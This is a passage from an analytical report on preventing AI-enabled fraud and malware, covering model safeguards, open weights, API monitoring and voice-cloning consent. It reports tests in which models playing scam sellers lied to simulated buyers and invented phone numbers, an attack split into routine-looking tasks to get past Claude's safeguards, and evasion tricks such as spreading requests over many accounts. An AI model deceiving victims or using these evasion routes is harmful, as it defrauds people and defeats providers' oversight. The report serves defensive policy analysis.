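| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 23.8% |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 0.003% |
| Visits to the purchase page | 28 | 0.000008% |

If all 28 visitors had completed their orders, the spammers would have made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. The orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $8 per million messages. Commercial spam senders charged nearly $80 per million at the time, so a spammer who hired one would have lost money. The researchers inferred that Storm's operators were probably sending this spam for themselves. The margin was clearly thin, although the figures come from one campaign on one botnet and 28 orders is a small sample.

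An extra cent per message would have cost spammers in that position $10,000 per million messages, more than a thousand times what the messages brought in. The voice-fraud caller in the earlier invented example, who makes $1.45 profit per call, would barely notice a cent. Raising the cost of delivery is therefore a much more promising way to stop bulk advertising than to stop fraudulent calls. AI could narrow this difference, because if personalized messages drew ten times as many buyers, a spammer could pay ten times as much to deliver each one.

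### Profit centres and support centres

Many offenders buy their resources from other criminals. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) divides this trade into profit centres and support centres. Profit centres bring in money from people outside the trade, for example by selling imitation handbags or demanding ransoms. Support centres sell offenders what they need, such as infected computers and fake accounts.

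Thomas and colleagues give the example of a spammer who advertises imitation handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts from a merchant, who pays other people for internet addresses that haven't been blocked, for foreign SIM cards and for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. Everyone in this chain ultimately depends on the money from handbag buyers. Cutting off that income would hurt them all, while making SIM cards more expensive would hurt the account merchant and every kind of offender who buys accounts.

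Pressure on a profit centre can work quickly. Between 2008 and 2010, sellers of fake antivirus programs took about $130 million from people who believed their computers were infected. According to Thomas and colleagues, the business stopped abruptly in 2011, after banks, police and security researchers froze its payments and dismantled a botnet that distributed the software. Ransomware replaced it as the leading scheme of this kind in 2012 and 2013. The best-known version took payment in Bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, so it didn't need card payments, which had been a scarce resource for fake antivirus. A resource map can therefore go out of date as soon as offenders change how they collect money.

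The effect of pressure on support centres depends on how much it raises their costs. CAPTCHAs raised them very little, since low-paid workers would solve a thousand for as little as $1, with over 98% accuracy. Phone verification raised the price of a thousand Google accounts from roughly $30 to $500, although criminals later found easier ways to obtain foreign SIM cards. The price of a resource also has to be weighed against how long it lasts, since an offender can use a CAPTCHA solution only once, while a hijacked account works until its owner recovers it.

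Thomas and colleagues define support centres as having no credible non-criminal use, so closing one does almost no harm to honest people. An ordinary voice-cloning service doesn't fit this definition, even if many scammers use it, because honest people use it too. A chatbot sold for fraud might fit. The fourth step of the procedure will therefore often rule out a broad block on AI providers but allow a block on criminal suppliers.

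Evidence from underground markets calls for some caution. An advertised price doesn't prove a sale, and some sellers asked as much as $20 to solve a thousand CAPTCHAs when others charged $1. Thomas and colleagues leave open how widely criminals buy these services. Researchers also have a harder time observing criminals who make everything they need themselves.

### Testing whether the offenders are scattered

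If many offenders depend on a few experienced people, removing those people might do more than blocking any single resource. Ma and colleagues found signs of such concentration when they linked victims' reports to common campaigns. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) looked at the offenders' side using data from Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments by 50,761 accounts, made between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities about fraud.

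They assigned each community to one of six stages, according to its main subject:

- capability, such as hacking tools;
- data acquisition, such as stolen card numbers;
- technique, meaning methods of fraud;
- identity, meaning forged documents;
- execution, meaning the fraud against a bank;
- extraction, meaning laundering the money.

Of all accounts, 71.6% posted in only one stage and another 19.6% in two. Sundriyal and colleagues describe this combined 91.2% as contributing to a single community, which their own figures contradict. The typical account in this group was active for less than a day. The remaining 8.8% posted in three or more stages and wrote 48.4% of everything in the sample. Among them, 89 accounts posted in all three later stages and at least one of the earlier ones. These accounts typically stayed for more than two years and wrote 6.8% of the content.

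The later stages also shared fewer users than expected by chance. Only 481 accounts posted about both forged identities and laundering, compared with an expected 1,606. This suggests that many people specialise in one late step, so a fraudster who needs both documents and laundering may have to find two suppliers.

Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that enforcement should focus on the small group that connects the stages, especially the 89 accounts. Investigators would at least have long histories to examine. But the researchers measured posting, and somebody who writes about every step of fraud may be a teacher, a boaster or an undercover officer. One person can also run several accounts. Even if all 89 belong to active criminals, the data don't show how much fraud would stop without them or how quickly other users would replace them.

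Police action against forums gives some reason for doubt. The same study mentions that a successor called BreachForums appeared soon after the authorities took down RaidForums in 2022. Determining how much such an operation achieves would require research on displacement, the part of a suppressed harm that returns in another form.

The forum also gives some indication of where interest in AI lies. Sundriyal and colleagues searched for 32 AI-related expressions, from ChatGPT to voice cloning, and found them in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.3% of the total. The hacking community produced 62% of these. The first mention in the execution stage came in May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first in the extraction stage came in February 2025, 27 months after the release.

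These delays are poor estimates of how long AI takes to reach fraudsters. Each depends on the first mention in its stage, and the two stages had only three and five mentions, so a single post could have changed either delay by months. The low totals are more informative, since at the forum's average rate there would have been about 19 mentions in the execution stage and 33 in the extraction stage. But they may understate use, because a launderer who uses a chatbot to write to money mules has no particular reason to discuss it on the forum.

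Forum data also miss private chats, marketplaces, most communities that use other languages, and any in-person training at the scam centres in Southeast Asia. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people working on the later stages use little AI, are slow to adopt it, or don't discuss it in semi-public forums. Their data end in January 2026, so they don't cover the rapid progress in AI since then.

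### Draft maps for voice fraud and malware

The choice of stages can determine which resources a map includes. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) divides fraud into six stages at which criminals might seek information: planning, gathering intelligence, falsification, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. The list is sensible for testing what help an AI model gives, but it has no separate stage for moving the money after the victim has paid, so a map based on it alone could miss the money mule. Sundriyal and colleagues' extraction stage covers this step.

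The table below combines the two approaches. The replacement-cost ratings are judgements, meant as a starting point for someone with better data. The prices in the malware rows come from Thomas and colleagues and from Levchenko and colleagues, and are more than ten years old.

| Misuse | Resource | Main suppliers | Replacement cost | Legitimate use a block would hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice fraud | Recording of the voice | Social media, voicemail, an earlier call | Very low, since seconds of speech are enough | Anyone who posts videos |
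| Voice fraud | Cloning tool | Commercial services, open-weight models | Low | Audiobook producers, people losing their speech |
| Voice fraud | Phone line with a false number | Internet telephone services, carriers | Low while some carriers accept false numbers | Companies that display a central number |
| Voice fraud | Someone or something to talk | Scam centres, automated voice systems | Low to moderate | Customer-service lines, if the block covers voice systems |
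| Voice fraud | Way to receive the money | Money mules, shell companies, cash-transfer agents | Moderate, perhaps high for large sums | People who send urgent payments |
| Malware | Code | Underground sellers, public code, AI models | Low and probably falling | Programmers, security researchers |
| Malware | Access to victims' computers | Phishing, sellers of infected machines | Moderate; once $100–180 per thousand machines in the US and UK | Almost none if the block hits only criminal sellers |
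| Malware | Server to control the program | Hosting companies, infected computers | Low; once about $30 a month | Little if the host removes only that server |
| Malware | Way to turn the ransom or stolen data into money | Cryptocurrency exchanges, buyers of stolen data | Uncertain | Ordinary users of the exchange |

Disrupting access to victims' computers looks like a more promising way to limit malware than restricting the code. Thomas and colleagues cite a finding that sellers of infected machines distributed at least 60% of the most common malware families in 2011, so many offenders then relied on the same kind of supplier. If that is still true, preventing AI models from writing malicious code would withhold something offenders can easily get elsewhere, while disrupting the sellers would affect many offenders at once. The case for restricting models becomes stronger if AI also makes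 it much easier to break into computers, because offenders would then need the sellers less.

In voice fraud, a way to receive the money is probably the scarcest resource, since the caller usually needs another person's help and a bank can close the account. But it is probably easier to replace than a spam shop's bank. A shop must wait while a bank examines its business, whereas a money mule may already have an ordinary account and can lend it immediately. Thomas and colleagues add that many mules are reportedly victims themselves, recruited through offers of well-paid work from home, so new ones may not be hard to find. Before relying on account closures, a bank should measure how long a mule account runs before the first complaint, how much money passes through it, and how soon the same group starts using another.

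## Restricting what the model can do

A developer can restrict an AI model before any offender has used it, which is earlier than a telephone carrier or a bank can act. Offenders can respond by choosing a different model, so the value of a restriction depends on which other models are available as well as on how well it works.

### The options, and which ones survive publication

Developers can remove harmful material from a model's training data, as OpenAI did with violent and sexual images when it built the image generator DALL-E 2. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a review with advisers from 30 countries, cites early evidence that filtering works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Filtering therefore looks less promising against cheap misuse such as scams.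 Scam messages consist of ordinary polite sentences, and a model that can write a payment reminder for a bank can also write one for somebody posing as a bank.

Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. People rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones the raters prefer. Refusals have become more reliable, but a spammer can make ten attempts at almost no cost, and Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers still get past safeguards about half the time with that many.

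Filters are separate programs that check what the user asks for or what the model produces. They can block harmless requests. In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell found that DALL-E 2 refused a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They suggest judging users by a series of outputs instead of a single one, since someone who repeatedly produces suspicious text is more likely to be misusing the model.

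A watermark makes a model's output easier to trace. To watermark text, a developer makes the model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that a detector can find in a long enough passage. Paraphrasing can weaken the pattern. A provider could instead store everything its model writes and compare suspicious messages with the archive, although this takes a lot of computing and raises privacy concerns.

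Finally, a developer can delay a model's release, or keep its weights (the parameters) private and offer the model only through an API. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives two examples of delay. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after it opened access through its own servers.

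| Option | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Probably the most, because the model never learned the material |
| Training to refuse | An obstacle for casual users, but not for skilled ones |
| Filters on requests and outputs | Only what the person running the model chooses to keep |
| Watermarking | Sometimes a trace, if the developer built the mark into the weights |
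| Delayed release | The time that defenders have already gained |
| Withheld weights | Nothing |

Researchers have also tried "unlearning", which aims to remove a harmful ability from a model after training, but Bengio and colleagues report that others can reverse it with little effort. They consider safeguards for open-weight models immature overall. Tracing outputs to the model that made them has somewhat better prospects. Anderljung and Hazell describe a technique that gives each copy of an image model its own fingerprint, which appears in every picture that copy makes. They also suggest that developers train a program to recognise the output of their open-weight models and keep it private, so that offenders can't test their work against it.

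### When a restriction is worth its cost

Anderljung and Hazell set out three conditions that favour restricting a capability: measures at later stages are not effective enough, the harm from misuse is large, and the restriction can target misuse without affecting much legitimate use. They treat these more as considerations to weigh than as strict tests. An app made to remove the clothes from photographs of real people is an easy case because it has little legitimate value. A model that predicts which molecules are toxic is a harder case because drug developers need it, but the possible harm is severe enough to justify spending a lot on a well-targeted restriction.

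Fraud with a general-purpose model meets the conditions less clearly. The total harm is large, but so is the legitimate use, and email filters and bank checks already stop some of the fraud. These later measures are also likely to be better targeted, as Anderljung and Hazell argue. A model provider may see only a request for a friendly message about an unpaid invoice, while an email company can also see who sent the message, how many people received it and where its link leads.

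Anderljung and Hazell apply this reasoning to spear phishing, phishing tailored to a particular victim. The text may look exactly like a marketing email, so a model that refused to write it would also refuse many honest customers, while a determined offender could adapt a model to write it anyway. They therefore recommend offering advanced models through an API, recording suspicious requests, and investigating users who make them repeatedly. But they think the most effective measures may be at the receiving end. For example, a program can check whether the sender's address imitates one of the recipient's contacts, without having to determine whether AI wrote the message.

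To compare such measures, they express the Misuse-Use Tradeoff as a score:

score = value ratio × targetedness ratio

The value ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use:

value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

The targetedness ratio compares what the restriction does to each:

targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

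Multiplied together, the two ratios equal the harm prevented divided by the use value lost, so a restriction with a score above 1 does more good than damage, before counting the cost of running it. (In their text, Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness the other way up, as the loss of use value divided by the reduction in harm. That would give the worst restrictions the highest scores, so the printed formula must be the one they meant.)

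Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's legitimate use is worth $100 million a year and its misuse does $25 million of harm. A filter that stops 60% of the misuse and 2% of the legitimate use prevents $15 million of harm and loses $2 million of value. Its score, the harm prevented divided by the value lost, is 7.5.

The formula has no term for offenders who switch to another model when the filter stops them. The following version, which is not Anderljung and Hazell's, adds one:

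score = value ratio × targetedness ratio × (1 − share of blocked misuse that switches)

If half of the blocked misuse moves to another model and does the same harm there, the score falls to 3.75. Once about 87% switches, the filter prevents less than $2 million of harm and is no longer worth its cost. A less precise filter that stopped 10% of legitimate use instead of 2% would start with a score of 1.5, and would no longer be worth its cost once a third of the blocked misuse switched.

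This calculation assumes that honest users blocked by the filter stay and lose the value. If they switch as readily as the offenders, the loss shrinks in the same proportion as the benefit, so the score remains 7.5 even though the filter hardly affects anyone. A developer should therefore look at the amount of harm prevented as well as the score.

Some detection tools are too inaccurate to pass even without switching. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI program that recognised 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. A misuse filter with those error rates would score only about 0.7 in the example.

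### What safeguards do in tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examined how much help criminals could get from 14 language models. The study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, covers romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. For each crime, the researchers wrote requests as if from a lone offender without technical skills, a lone offender with them, and an organised group.

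Every conversation had twelve fixed requests, two for each of the six stages of fraud the institute had identified. In one version the user stated a criminal purpose, and in the other an innocent reason for wanting the same information. The conversations produced 20,088 answers. Another language model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales, using criteria the researchers had developed with law-enforcement and policy experts. The first scale measured whether the user could act on the answer directly, and the second whether it offered more than a web search would.

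On the first scale, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Just 5.6% scored 4 or more, the level at which the material is ready to use. That share was 22.5% for two "uncensored" models, which are open-weight models modified to comply with harmful requests.

The choice of model made more difference to that score than the type of crime, the offender's skill or the wording of the request. When the user gave an innocent reason, the average predicted score ranged from 1.45 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.26 for an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model that was already old by then. Size and newness did not predict how much a model helped. Safeguards are a likely explanation, but the researchers didn't compare either uncensored model with its original, so they couldn't isolate the safeguards' effect.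 Safeguards also don't explain everything, since Mistral Medium, which nobody had uncensored, scored highest on the second scale.

Giving an innocent reason raised scores by 0.86 points on the first scale and 1.20 on the second. The difference was largest for identity theft, where the requests were more technical and the models refused almost everything if the user admitted to a crime. Providers can relax these refusals for security professionals they have vetted, although illegal resellers may get some of that access.

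These results probably understate what a determined offender could get, because the researchers tried only simple ways around the safeguards and most of the models dated from 2025 or earlier. They tested only text, so the results don't apply to voice cloning.

A scammer may want a model to talk to victims instead of giving advice. Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested ten more recent models on a common trick in online marketplaces, where a seller offers an item for free, collects a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire instructed each model to play a seller of patio furniture and get the buyer to send $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. The instructions didn't contain the word "scam", and Squire didn't try to get around the safeguards. The same model also played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded.

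Of 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance.

| Model | Buyer paid in advance (of 120) | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 104 | 1 | 2 |
| GLM (Z.ai) | 102 | 0 | 10 |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 99 | 13 | 4 |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 92 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 90 | 0 | 29 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 89 | 0 | 12 |
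| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 78 | 0 | 41 |
| Muse (Meta) | 58 | 55 | 1 |
| Opus (Anthropic) | 25 | 7 | 88 |
| Grok (xAI) | 0 | 120 | 0 |

In most of the remaining conversations, the buyer left without paying. All of those buyers were guarded and wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found. In 16 conversations Kimi gave such a buyer an invented phone number, and the buyer paid every time. In 133 conversations the buyer paid even though the seller had identified a possible scam in its written reasoning or messages. In one of these, Sonnet had no furniture to deliver, but it described the deal as legitimate in its reasoning and wrote "I do intend to deliver".

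Squire's buyers all wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, so the 61% is not an estimate of how many real people would pay. The cost is more informative, since running both sides of the conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents per conversation. If only one real conversation in a thousand ended in a $35 payment, the scammer would still spend about $15 on the model for each success, plus whatever the marketplace and payment accounts cost.

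Grok's refusals protected every simulated buyer, but a real scammer could have moved to any of seven models that each collected the money in at least 78 of 120 conversations. In the extended formula, the share that switches would be close to 100% unless the other providers refused too. Refusing also turns away honest sellers, since someone who really is giving away furniture may reasonably charge for delivery. Opus usually agreed to payment on delivery, which is a much better targeted safeguard than refusing because an honest seller loses little by it while a scammer gets nothing.

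### Who has to wait when a developer withholds the weights

If offenders can switch to an open-weight model, one response is to publish fewer of them. Commey uses a welfare model to examine whom this would delay, dividing the people affected into sophisticated adversaries, such as states and large criminal groups; opportunistic offenders, who use whatever is easy to get; and defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain widely used software.

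Adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute while the developer withholds the model. They might use a foreign model, buy access through an intermediary or, in the case of adversaries, steal the weights. Each group finds substitutes at a rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ years. The chance that a member of the group has one after *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

Publishing the weights gives the model to everyone at once. If the model is worth *q* to a group, publication therefore adds, on average:

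*q* × e^(−λ*t*)

Commey's baseline assumes that adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute and defenders 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having one and a defender 50%. Publication would then add 0.39*q* to the adversary and 0.50*q* to the defender, so withholding holds back the defender more. Publication instead helps adversaries more if defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries do, or if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence.

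Opportunistic offenders, including most small scammers and spammers, gain almost the full value from publication because they have few other ways to get the capability. The case for withholding therefore seems strong where they lack an adequate substitute. AISI's results with the small uncensored Llama suggest that they already have one for writing scam material, but withholding a new model could still keep them from abilities that no open-weight model yet has, such as finding unknown flaws in software.

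Commey also explains why safeguards can be worth including in an open-weight model even if skilled users can remove them. Leaving aside other benefits and lasting losses, they help when:

share of opportunistic misuse deterred × harm from that misuse > share of defensive work obstructed × value of that work

The baseline assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and obstruct 13% of defensive work. No one has measured either figure. The 62% seems optimistic for fraud if offenders can download a ready-made uncensored version, because they then need no skill.

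Another policy is to give selected defenders the model first and publish it later. The head start helps only if they put their protection in place before publication and before adversaries find a substitute. If defenders take an average of 4.8 months and adversaries an average of 1.05 years, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If the averages are two years for defenders and three months for adversaries, it succeeds only 11% of the time.

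Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, keeping the model private in 18.3%, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the range of assumptions tested. Keeping the model private was best in 32.3% of cases with a wider range and 7.7% with a narrower one. The results are more useful for showing which conditions favor each policy. Keeping the model private did best where opportunistic misuse was severe, and publishing with safeguards did best where many independent defenders could use the model productively.

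Safeguards can obstruct defenders. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which refused because the attack records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on their own machines. OpenAI later traced the attack to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face still recommended safeguards on commercial models, with a vetted private model as a fallback.

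### The dispute over open weights

Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open-weight models can reduce safety, because people with no supervised alternative turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips or private copies, where nobody can observe what they do. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used prohibited AI tools. Gomes adds that many poorer countries can't train their own models and depend on open-weight ones. Gomes proposes leaving weights widely available and building controls into the chips that run them.

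The evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but it doesn't show that evasion cancels out the benefit. Chip smugglers and office workers also differ from scammers. An employee might use a supervised tool if the employer provided one, whereas a scammer has a strong reason to avoid supervision. Controls in chips would do little against cheap fraud for many years, because small models run on computers that people already own. Gomes acknowledges that existing hardware is a difficulty.

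*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) is more restrictive and would let developers publish a powerful model only after demonstrating that they can manage its risks. It stresses that a developer can never recall published weights and can seldom enforce a licence. Meta's models, for example, were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited. A developer who withholds a model by mistake can publish it later but cannot undo a mistaken release, which is a good reason for caution with new capabilities. That reason is weaker for scam emails, which published models can already write.

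Once weights are public, the websites that host them (model hubs) can still remove harmful versions. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) studied eight hubs for image models. They found 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised a service that at least one hub prohibited or restricted, counting versions and copies separately. About 76% offered sexual content and 38% infringed intellectual property.

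Removing a model from one hub often had limited effect. Hubs had copied about 41% of the models from one another, and 12% remained available through a site called CivArchive after their original hosts had banned them. On 23 April 2025 the largest hub, Civitai, tightened its rules, and the next day many of its harmful models appeared on CivArchive. The timing strongly suggests, but doesn't prove, that this was a reaction to the new rules. The rules also had little visible effect on new uploads of harmful models to Civitai, which went from 451 in April to 446 in May.

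The copies are more concentrated than these figures suggest. CivArchive doesn't store the files itself, and Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of them to 424 accounts on Hugging Face. Hugging Face could remove many copies at once, although users could probably open new accounts and upload the files again quickly.

Only 58 of the 23,947 models were labelled "spam and deception". This may mean that few fraudsters want a specialised image model, since an ordinary one can produce a convincing profile picture. It may also mean that people who make models for fraud don't advertise them under searchable words. Either way, the study gives little reason to expect that policing image hubs would reduce fraud. Hubs for voice models might matter more, but Wang and colleagues did not examine them.

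### How much time a restriction buys

Restricting what a closed model can do delays offenders until an open-weight model can do the same thing. Researchers usually estimate this delay by choosing an open-weight model and finding how long ago a closed model first performed equally well.

| Source | What it compares | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General performance | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |
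| Barry | Cyber abilities | 6–7 months for GLM-5.3 |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 narrow cyber tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 months for DeepSeek V4-Pro |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. On 3 December 2026, it put the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, about three months behind the frontier and the best American one about six months behind. If only the United States stopped its companies from publishing weights, offenders could still download the Chinese model, so the ban would gain no time on this measure.

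The lag is longer for the abilities that matter most for malware. Barry estimates it at about half a year in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. AISI found a slightly shorter lag on narrow tasks, down from 6–10 months in its 2025 tests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shorter lag leaves defenders less time to prepare. Cost is falling too. Commey cites AISI's estimates that model usage for a long simulated attack on a computer network costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

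Assessments differ on how dangerous the available models already are. An article in Lawfare describes open-weight models as "extremely useful in orchestrating various offensive cybersecurity tasks". But AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 before its weights were released and found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). These assessments can both be right, since an attacker doesn't need the best model to break into a poorly protected computer.

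A restriction on a new general ability therefore delays offenders by roughly three months, and one on a new cyber ability by perhaps four to seven. These are averages from test scores, and offenders may need longer to put a model to use. A few months' delay can help against malware if software companies use the time to find and repair the flaws that the new model could exploit. Restricting the newest model causes almost no delay for spam and scam scripts, because older open-weight models are good enough to write them. The estimates don't cover voice cloning, but a caller who already has a cloning program on his own computer isn't delayed when a commercial service tightens its rules.

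The largest open-weight models are a partial exception. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, and few small offenders own that many. Offenders can cheaply rent access from a company that hosts the model, as Squire did for the marketplace test, but that company can check who its customers are and close their accounts.

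## Controlling accounts and access through the API

A company that hosts a model, whether its own or an open-weight one, has much more information about each request than the model does. The model receives the request and usually the earlier messages in the conversation. The company also knows which account sent the request, how the customer pays, the internet address it came from, how much the account has used the service, and whether other accounts share its payment card or internet address.

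These records matter because an offender can divide a harmful job into pieces that look harmless. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, had done this with its model Claude. They posed as employees of a security firm and split an attack on about 30 organisations into small technical tasks that each looked routine.

Even a poor filter can be useful if the provider counts each account's flags over many requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter flags 10% of an offender's requests and 1% of an honest customer's. If every customer sends 100 requests and the provider investigates only accounts with five or more flags, it will pick out about 98% of the offenders and 0.3% of the honest customers.

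Some legitimate customers, such as security researchers, may also trigger the filter often. Offenders can spread the 100 requests over 20 accounts, so that each account sends only five and almost none collects five flags. The provider then has to notice that the accounts belong to the same person, which is easier if opening an account requires something that is hard to get in quantity.

### Identity checks and rate limits

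Four of the six voice-cloning services that Consumer Reports tested (Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript) asked new customers only for a name and an email address, according to Claburn, a reporter for The Register. A scammer who loses such an account can open another in minutes, because email addresses are easy to get. A phone number, payment card or identity document is harder to replace and may also help investigators find the user. However, requiring any of these takes some privacy from honest customers, and requiring identity documents excludes people who have none.

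Identity checks also strengthen rate limits, which cap how much one account can do in a given time. Suppose that a provider lets each account generate 200 messages a day and that a spammer wants a million personalised messages a day. The spammer needs 5,000 accounts. If each account lasts ten days before the provider closes it, the cost depends on the price of an account:

| Check at sign-up | Price per account | Cost per million messages |
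|---|---|---|
| None | 3 cents | $15 |
| Phone number | 50 cents | $250 |

The two prices are roughly what criminals paid for Google accounts before and after Google introduced phone verification, and the other numbers are invented. If personal messages brought in ten times the $8 per million that the Storm botnet's spam did, the spammer would earn $80 per million, enough to cover the cost of unverified accounts but not verified ones.

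Rate limits do little against offences that need only a small amount of output. A spammer who sends everyone the same advertisement has to generate it only once. If Deborah Del Mastro's caller used a cloning service, he needed to clone only one voice and generate perhaps a few minutes of speech. Limits are more useful against personalised spam, automated conversations with victims, and AI agents that attack many computers at once.

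### Consent checks for cloned voices

A voice-cloning service can require the cooperation of the person whose voice is being cloned, which a scammer usually can't get. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* called for a technical mechanism to confirm the speaker's consent. The two services that already had one show that its effectiveness depends heavily on its design. NBC Miami reports that Resemble AI required the customer to record the voice live, but the testers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement, which is hard to fake without first cloning the voice on another service.

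Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study had a small sample, relied partly on companies' own reports, and got no reply from some of them. The results also show only how things stood in March 2025.

At least one of the six services has changed since. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared for regulators, describes tests of Speechify. By July 2026 the service had kept its tick-box and added a script for the speaker to read, but the testers found that it accepted recordings of other words and that customers could avoid the script by uploading an audio file. It still asked for only an email address at sign-up. The complaint is an advocacy document, but a regulator could easily repeat its tests. It covers only Speechify, so checking the other five services would require new tests.

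The testers also asked Speechify to read out known scam scripts, including one in which a frightened grandchild has been arrested after a car accident and needs $5,000 for bail. Speechify produced the audio for all of them. It missed a chance to screen for fraud, because a cloning service has the whole script before anyone hears it, while a telephone carrier normally knows only that a call is taking place. A novelist or a fraud-awareness trainer might submit the same words, so it would be better to ask for proof of consent than to refuse outright.

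A good consent check would give the speaker a new sentence to read each time, then confirm that the recording contains those words and that the voice matches the sample. Honest users who have already lost the ability to speak couldn't pass this check, and may have only old recordings to clone. The service would need another way to approve them, such as a document from a speech therapist, and scammers would try to use that route too.

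Price is a weak barrier to misuse. Speechify advertises its cheapest plan with voice cloning at $19 a month, and the Federation alleges that the company charges for a full year, which would be $228. Even that is far less than the $5,400 that Del Mastro's caller took from one victim.

### Why most alarms are false

Malicious customers are rare, so even an accurate detector mostly flags honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 100,000 accounts and that 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones:

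- malicious accounts flagged: 90% of 100 = 90
- honest accounts flagged: 1% of 99,900 = 999

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 1 in 12. A provider that closed every flagged account would lose 11 honest customers for each offender it removed. If only 1 account in 10,000 were malicious, about 1 flag in 112 would be right.

One remedy is to have a staff member read the history of each flagged account. Suppose this reviewer confirms 90% of the offenders and clears 95% of the honest customers. That leaves 81 offenders and 50 honest customers flagged, so about 62% of the remaining flags are correct. However, 19 offenders now escape instead of 10, and someone has to read 1,089 histories.

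The second check has to use different evidence from the first. If the detector flags an account for containing attack code and the reviewer judges it on the same code, many security researchers will fail both checks. A reviewer who cleared only half of the honest customers would leave 500 of them flagged along with the 81 offenders, so only about 1 in 7 of the remaining flags would be right. Payment records or the age of the account would help more than another look at the code.

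Another remedy is graduated friction, which means responding to a weak suspicion with a small obstacle and to a stronger one with a larger obstacle. The provider might slow the account down, then ask for proof of identity, and close it only if the suspicion remains. Suppose that 10% of the honest customers and 60% of the offenders give up when the provider asks for identification:

| Response to the 1,089 flags | Offenders stopped | Honest customers lost |
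|---|---|---|
| Close every account | 90 | 999 |
| Close the accounts that a reviewer confirms | 81 | 50 |
| Ask for identification | 54 | 100 |
| Ask for identification, then review those who comply | 86 | 145 |

The best response depends on the harm. For spam, the reviewer alone is probably enough, since five more offenders matter less than 95 more lost customers. For accounts attacking hospitals, the provider should accept losing the additional customers. Asking for identification on its own performs badly in this example, but the provider can do it automatically and immediately, a benefit the table omits.

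### What monitoring and bans have achieved

The speed of enforcement matters a great deal for malware. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent to find a way in, with almost no further instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. A provider that reviewed suspicious accounts the next morning would have been too late to stop the attack.

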